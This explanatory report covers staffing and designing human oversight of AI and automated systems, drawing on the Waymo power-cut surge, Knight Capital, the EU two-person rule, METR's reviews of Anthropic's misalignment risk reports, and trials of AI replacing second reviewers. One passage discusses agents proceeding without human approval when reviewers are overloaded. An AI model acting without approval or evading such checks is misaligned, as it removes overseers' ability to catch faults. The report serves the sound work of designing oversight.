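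No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared different numbers of people overseeing the same AI system, or removed one of them partway through. The closest evidence comes from Cymek's control room study, in which people monitored conventional automation alone or in pairs. The advice here on queues and availability is therefore based on arithmetic, and the advice on second reviewers is based on analogy with nurses, inspectors and pilots. The failures at Waymo and Knight Capital are real examples of what can go wrong, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how often it happens.

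### When requests triple

Suppose a company's AI agents send 600 requests for approval an hour, and each reviewer can clear 30. Twenty-five reviewers can clear 750, so they are busy 80 per cent of the time. Then a fault that affects many of the agents, such as a supplier's website changing its layout, triples the requests to 1,800 an hour. The backlog grows by 1,050 an hour. If the fault lasts one hour, the reviewers need another seven hours to catch up, because they can clear only 150 more requests an hour than normally arrive.

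A request that arrives at the end of the bad hour waits 84 minutes if the reviewers take requests in order. If three reviewers are off sick, the same fault leaves a backlog that takes 19 hours to clear.

The table shows several ways the company could prepare. Costs are based on $600,000 a year for each position staffed around the clock, as in the chemical plant example.

| Arrangement | Largest backlog | Time to clear it | Main cost |
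|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 1,050 | 7 hours | Delay |
| 5 spare reviewers on every shift | 900 | 3 hours | $3 million a year |
| 35 spare reviewers on every shift | Almost none during the fault | – | $21 million a year |
| 20 cross-trained staff who join after half an hour | 750 | 1 hour | Training, and their own work stops |
| Someone pauses the affected agents after 10 minutes | 175 | 70 minutes | The paused agents do no work |

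Five spare reviewers barely reduce the peak backlog but more than halve the recovery time. Cross-trained staff reduce both further and cost less, provided they arrive and still know the work. If they are out of practice and handle only 15 requests an hour each, the backlog peaks at 900 and takes two hours to clear. They also can't come if the same fault has caused an emergency in their own department.

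Only the 35 spare reviewers keep the backlog smaller than pausing the affected agents does, and pausing needs no extra reviewers. But someone who isn't clearing the queue has to notice that the new requests have a common cause. That person may also be able to answer the shared question once for all the agents. A wrong answer would then be applied hundreds of times, so it would be good for a second person to decide independently.

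The company also has to decide what agents do when nobody answers a request for approval. If they go ahead, they act without human approval just when a fault is spreading. If they wait, the only harm is delay, as long as it is safe to pause. An agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more harm by stopping than by finishing, so it should ask for approval before it starts.

Reviewers can also hide the problem by speeding up. To keep up with 1,800 requests, each reviewer would have to cut the time spent on a request from two minutes to 50 seconds. The queue would look normal, and managers would learn about the skimming only if someone rechecked a sample of approvals.

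### Waymo's taxis in the dark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it.

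In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help.

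Waymo warned that this count includes some stops for ordinary traffic. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo added in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The failures still mattered because a few cars stopped in bad places. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. An ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the power cut. The surge overloaded both the people who helped the cars and the people who answered Waymo's emergency hotline. City staff rang the hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The mayor got through quickly by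 contacting an executive.

### Why 70 assistants were not enough

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. That was two months after the power cut, so the number on duty that evening may have been different.

Headcount alone doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo says an answer usually takes seconds. If each took half a minute, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, which is more than the number of dark signals the company reported its cars crossing all day. Perhaps answers took far longer than usual, requests came in bursts, or few of the 70 could help. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo explained that each request goes only to someone certified for that type. The company declined to give the number of requests, calling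 it immaterial. Without that number or the number of qualified people, outsiders can't tell how many more assistants would have prevented the delays.

The letter also describes four assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one centre fails, its work moves automatically to the others, and Waymo can bring in more assistants. This is sensible protection against losing a building or an internet connection. It protects less well against a surge in demand, because the centres share that demand and may all be short of spare capacity at once.

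Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timing supports him, since signals had been out since noon and almost an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of the service. But Waymo's incident response manager told the March hearing that the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. The electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had also been too optimistic.

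Waiting for an answer was also unsafe. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking other taxis. An assistant who helps one car at a time may not see which car has to move first. Similarly, a paused AI agent in an office could lock a file that twenty other agents need.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly tried to make the next surge smaller and to notice it sooner. By the end of January 2026, it had an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. Staff could also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives every car there more context, so the cars send fewer questions. This works like the single answer to a shared fault in the agents example. The approach suits a failure the company has seen before, while spare people are more useful in one nobody has planned for.

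Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call in many more people in an emergency. Waymo described extra training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Its representatives would not say when the company would have more capacity to respond.

Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), autonomous vehicle companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The rules also set training requirements for remote assistants. A response time is a better target than a staffing ratio because a company can meet it by adding staff or reducing the number of calls, and officials can test it by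 calling.

California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders and the public during a major disruption. Waymo described its response teams and its messages to riders, and the commission's staff approved an expansion of the service in August (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The staff checked whether the safety plan met the rules, but their review did not include a simulated power cut.

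A different approach is to reduce the fleet before trouble arrives, which lowers the load on every assistant. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes how Waymo tracked the rain during a storm, took cars off the road in advance and then paused the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. This approach also depends on a forecast, which isn't available for events such as a substation fire.

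### Knight Capital's missing reviewer

Software can do damage very quickly. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The system followed fixed instructions and used no AI, but people had the same oversight jobs to do.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened at Knight. A technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, and nobody had the job of checking the installation. That server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so when customers' orders arrived with that signal, the old function started.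 It kept buying and selling long after it had filled the orders, because Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had never retested the function.

Each of the other oversight jobs failed too:

- **Watching.** Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged behind when trading was heavy.
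- **Stepping in.** Staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers as well.
- **Stopping.** Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- **Investigating.** Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that particular problem without asking whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

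The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have caught the missed server and prevented the loss. If the check cost $200 in staff time, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss of this size in every 2.3 million installations. The second technician would have to inspect the installation directly, for example by comparing the code on all eight servers. A technician who only asked a colleague whether the installation was finished would probably have been told that it was.

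A rule for stopping the system might have helped almost as much. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Disconnecting it by mistake would also have been expensive, since it handled about one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Managers should therefore agree on the trigger in advance, for example any position at ten times its limit that nobody can explain within two minutes. The person who disconnects the system should not be the one looking for the fault, because that person will tend to want more time.

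*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the web engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns against reading the SEC's order as a full accident analysis. The SEC was establishing which rules Knight had broken, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The order also doesn't record how many earlier installations went well without a second check, or how many other checks Knight could have added with equally good reason.

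### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a second human reviewer for remote biometric identification, which means picking out people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

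The two-person rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses when the check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This could remove the protection in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm, such as a police arrest. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment known as the digital omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

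A hypothetical camera system illustrates what a second reviewer adds. It scans 100,000 faces and produces 110 matches, 10 of them true and 100 false. Each reviewer confirms 10 per cent of the false matches and rejects 10 per cent of the true ones.

| Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 9 |
| Two, with unconnected mistakes | 1 | about 8 |
| Two, with a fifth of their mistakes from a common cause | 2 to 3 | about 8 |

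With one reviewer, more than half the people the organisation acts against are misidentified. With two, the share falls to between a tenth and a quarter. The reviewers' errors could easily have a common cause, because both look at the same two photographs, and a resemblance strong enough to make the software report a false match may also mislead both of them.

The law requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly require the check to be blind. A recital, an explanatory note in the Act, allows the system's own operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic records of their separate checks could be enough. As the Sydney nurses showed, two checks can be recorded even when one person has told the other what to expect. An organisation can avoid this by having each reviewer enter a decision before seeing the other's. This advice comes from experiments on inspection and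 medicines, since nobody has yet tested Article 14(5) in operation.

Few companies could afford to require two approvals for everything. In the agents example, with reviewers busy 80 per cent of the time, the company would need 50 reviewers instead of 25. If only the riskiest 5 per cent of requests needed a second approval, about 26 would be enough.

### Outside reviewers of AI developers

AI developers judge whether their own systems are safe to use, and colleagues who check that judgement share an employer and often the same assumptions. An outside reviewer may not share those assumptions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has for example reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

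In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reason for the low risk matters for staffing, because limited ability stops being a protection once a more capable model arrives.

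The review was a primed check, like most of those on the Sydney wards. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they saw Anthropic's conclusion and the evidence Anthropic had selected. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reviewer's agreement under those conditions adds little confidence. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low, and a reviewer would agree 90 per cent of the time if it is low and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. The reviewer's agreement would make that person only about 86 per cent sure.

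Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since loosened the terms. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

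With more access, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about a different risk, AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but added that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

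METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on six people's reading of evidence that nobody else outside the company can examine.

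Writing before the new access began, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The objection about authority is hard to answer because METR can investigate and publish but can't stop a model from being used. Someone else must have the authority to do that.

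METR's public disagreement with Anthropic weakens the objection about closeness. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. A checker who just went along with the first person would not have written that. Friendly reviewers might still miss things that a stranger would question, and we can't tell from the disagreements on record how many others there should have been.

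An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such state requirement. An annual audit can't replace people on duty, because a fault that begins the day after one audit could continue for most of a year before the next.

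These reviews could be more independent if auditors used the test results and incident records to write down their own estimate of the risk before reading the developer's. This would take longer and require more staff on both sides. The case for it relies on an analogy with inspectors and nurses, but a developer could try it on one section of one report and count how many problems each side had found alone.

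## Whether an AI system can replace the second person

A second human checker costs a salary, gets tired and may be asleep when needed, so an employer may ask whether an AI system could do the job instead. There is good evidence that it can in some kinds of work, at least while it is working normally, but much less evidence about what happens when it is unavailable, or when it is wrong and nobody notices.

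### One person with AI against two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals each spent a day developing an idea for their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

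Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6 per cent higher and individuals with AI scored nearly 10 per cent higher, so individuals with AI did at least as well as the pairs. Adding a colleague when someone already had AI hardly changed the average score, although it may have made exceptional ideas more likely. About 15 per cent of pairs with AI reached the top tenth of all proposals, compared with about 8 per cent of individuals with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

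AI also supplied some of the missing colleague's knowledge. Among people working alone, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. The effect resembles cross-training, except that people may lose the extra knowledge when they lose the tool.

AI helped less with judging ideas. Everyone listed five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. A second checker's main job is to judge, so this result matters more for checking than the overall scores do.

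The experiment shows that AI can replace a colleague's contribution to a day of product development. The researchers did not switch the AI tool off partway through or plant a fault in it, so the experiment does not show whether AI can also replace the protection a colleague provides when something fails.

### Sweden's breast-screening trial

Breast screening is closer to the second checks that nurses and inspectors perform. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram, and Lund University says these specialists are in short supply. In 2021 and 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to reading with AI support.

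The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, close to the 44 per cent fall in workload that the trial measured.

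*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives these results alongside the trial's detection figures.

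| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher than with two radiologists. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so AI support met their standard. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers screening found.

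A second trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacement more directly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval from no change to 9 per cent more). AI alone found 2 per cent fewer than two radiologists (from 7 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more). For this task, the case for replacing one radiologist is strong.

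MASAI's main results include no separate figures for an AI outage or an undetected fault. An outage would leave a clinic staffed for 110 readings with 200 to do, or 82 per cent more work. But mammograms can usually wait a few days, so a short outage should do little harm.

An undetected fault could be much worse, because if the AI began to score cancers too low, only one radiologist would read those scans, with no marks from the AI to help. Even a routine software update can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist.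 An update that made the scores worse could raise that share, so a clinic should run a set of known cases through every new version before using it.

### Looking for errors in published research

In a study of research-checking, people assisted by AI were worse at finding serious errors than people working without it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study, find coding errors and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. The rest had to do everything through ChatGPT and were told not to read the study, data or code themselves.

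| | People only | People assisted by AI | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. After adjustment, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than teams without AI (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

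The AI-led results are out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, and the systems of late 2026 are far better at reading code and carrying out long tasks. The comparison between the first two groups may remain valid for longer, because AI-assisted teams were free to do everything that the other teams did. They may have relied on ChatGPT to find problems, or spent time on prompts that they could have spent reading code, but the experiment cannot show which.

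It also gives little reason to think people are good at this work. Across all three groups, the average team missed about 85 per cent of the known errors. A current AI system might find more errors than a human checker does, even if it misses many.

### People look less carefully after a machine has checked

In the control room and the paired inspections, some people relaxed when a human colleague shared the checking, and the same can happen when a machine shares it. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), one group searched circuit boards for defects alone, while another received boards that a robot had already inspected. The second group found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than the first group did.

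Radiologists are vulnerable too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Two readers who each find 71 per cent of such cancers would together find about 92 per cent if their misses were independent, but only 71 per cent if they always missed the same ones. A clinic that replaces one of the two readers with AI could therefore find far fewer of the cancers that the AI misses.

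AI support can still be better than a second person if the AI rarely fails. Suppose a radiologist with AI finds 90 per cent of the cancers that the AI marks and 39 per cent of those it does not, while two radiologists without AI find 80 per cent. If the AI marks 90 per cent of cancers, the radiologist finds 85 per cent of all cancers. If a fault lowers the share marked to 60 per cent, the radiologist finds only 70 per cent. The two arrangements find equally many cancers when the AI marks about 80 per cent, so the clinic needs to know if the share marked falls near that level.

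The British experiment used only ten readers and an unusually large number of AI errors, so the drop may differ in an ordinary clinic. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a trusted colleague therefore might not solve the problem.

A more accurate AI can make people less attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and gave them AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that those with higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse overall. This fits earlier research,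 cited by Cymek, in which people sometimes worked harder when their partner performed badly.

Giving people a worse AI system on purpose would be a strange remedy. Collins asks in the title of his post whether it is sometimes better for the human to be "asleep at the wheel". If the AI is more accurate than the recruiter, accepting its choice may give better results than overruling it. But a recruiter who always accepts the recommendation is no longer a second check, so the employer should not count them as one.

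Training may not be enough to keep people alert. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

### Skills may fade

A person can take over from AI only if they can still do the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera while the AI points out possible growths. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

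The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez points out that because the study was not randomised, a change in patients or the time of year could also explain the drop.

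*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian study, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
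|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal could have been anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher than before the AI was introduced. The study in Poland found an adjusted fall of 31 per cent in the odds of finding an adenoma, which is outside that range, though the two studies measured slightly different outcomes.

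Both results could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. That would not help much in an outage, which would be closer to the Polish study because people who normally rely on AI would suddenly have to work without it.

At a Japanese hospital, however, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline while they were still using AI in other examinations. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies there over three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved.

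*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the same journal, points to a less welcome result. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in examinations without AI as in those with it, and more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may simply have had more cancers. Either way, a clinic should track how many serious growths its doctors find as well as the total.

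### AI checkers can make the same mistakes

When one AI system checks another, nobody gets bored or loses practice. But the checker may have learned from similar data and make similar mistakes, which is another common-cause failure. Goel and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models often make the same errors, and that the overlap tends to be greater among more capable models. Using a model from a different company reduces the overlap but does not remove it. Both groups studied models older than those of late 2026, so an employer should measure how often the systems it uses make the same errors.

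Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 insurance claims and makes 50 errors. A person who checks the claims without seeing the AI's conclusions catches 70 per cent of errors, whatever their kind. An AI checker catches 90 per cent of the errors it would not make itself, but misses all the errors it would make. These figures are illustrative.

| Who checks | Share of errors the AI checker would also make | Errors left |
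|---|---|---|
| A person | – | 15 |
| The same AI model | 60% | 32 |
| A different AI model | 20% | 14 |
| A different AI model and a person, separately | 20% | 4 |

The different model catches slightly more errors than the person, although it cannot catch ten of them. It would lose this advantage if it shared more than about 22 per cent of the first model's mistakes. At 40 per cent, it would miss 23 errors. Using both the person and the different model works best, because each catches errors that the other misses.

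Running the same model twice can catch random slips, such as a skipped line. A second run is less useful when the model has misinterpreted a rule, because it will probably repeat the mistake. As with human checkers, giving the second run different information may help.

Planted faults are a poor way to measure this overlap, because the errors a manager invents may differ from those the AI makes. It is better to collect real errors that were discovered some other way, such as through customer complaints, and count how many the AI checker would have accepted. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings, serve this purpose in breast screening because they include some that everyone missed.

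### Where to put the AI, and when to remove the person

An employer can use AI in several places without relying on it for everything. The best place depends on which failure worries the employer most.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Result that would justify removing a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads first and sends risky cases to two people | Too much work for the available staff | In cases the AI rates as safe, a second person finds almost no extra errors |
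| AI is a blind second reader | One person's slips or tiredness | One person and the AI miss no more errors than two people, including errors found later |
| AI breaks ties between two people | Delay, or always accepting the senior person's view | The AI is right at least as often as the person who now settles disagreements |
| A different AI model checks the first | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | It catches at least as many of the first model's real errors as a person does |
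| The same AI model checks again | Random slips | It meets the same standard, which is less likely because it shares more errors |
| People regularly do some work without AI | Loss of skill and unnoticed AI faults | Work can safely stop during an outage, and another check reliably finds AI faults |

Letting the AI read first saves the most work, but an error in its score can affect everything that follows. A second reader who cannot see that score avoids this problem. When ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as a third reader, the radiologists could not see its results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists could not become less careful on seeing that the AI had found nothing, and the AI could still draw attention to something they had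 missed.

An AI tie-breaker is available at 3 am, when a manager may be asleep. But it is used only when two people disagree, so it cannot catch an error they both make. It also saves little money, because both people still do the whole job.

Having radiologists regularly read mammograms without AI need not add much work. If a clinic using MASAI's method had two radiologists read a random tenth of its mammograms without AI, it would need 119 readings per 100 women instead of 110, which is still about 40 per cent less work than double reading them all. The clinic could also run the AI on the same mammograms afterwards to see whether the radiologists had found cancers that the AI scored as safe.

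Nobody knows whether doing a tenth of the work without AI is enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. Giving people feedback on the work they do without AI might help, as feedback did when people monitored automation in Cymek's control room. Managers could at least use it to see who was losing skill.

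Sometimes a person makes an AI system's results worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial used only six cases and no real patients, but it shows why an employer should test the AI alone as well as with a person. If the AI does better alone, requiring a person to approve every answer may add errors as well as cost.

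Before removing the second person, an employer should compare three arrangements on the same real cases: two people, one person with AI, and AI alone. The employer should decide beforehand how many serious misses are acceptable. If an arrangement produces no serious misses in 300 cases, the employer can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of serious misses is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a serious miss.

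The employer should then test how the remaining person handles two kinds of AI failure. In the first test, a simulation, the AI gives plausible wrong answers and the person has to notice the errors. In the second, the AI is unavailable for a morning without warning, and the person has to do the work or stop it safely. If the person fails either test, the employer still needs the second person or another safeguard, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the second person on an ordinary day. If the person passes both, the second person may be more useful elsewhere, provided someone can still stop the AI at any hour.
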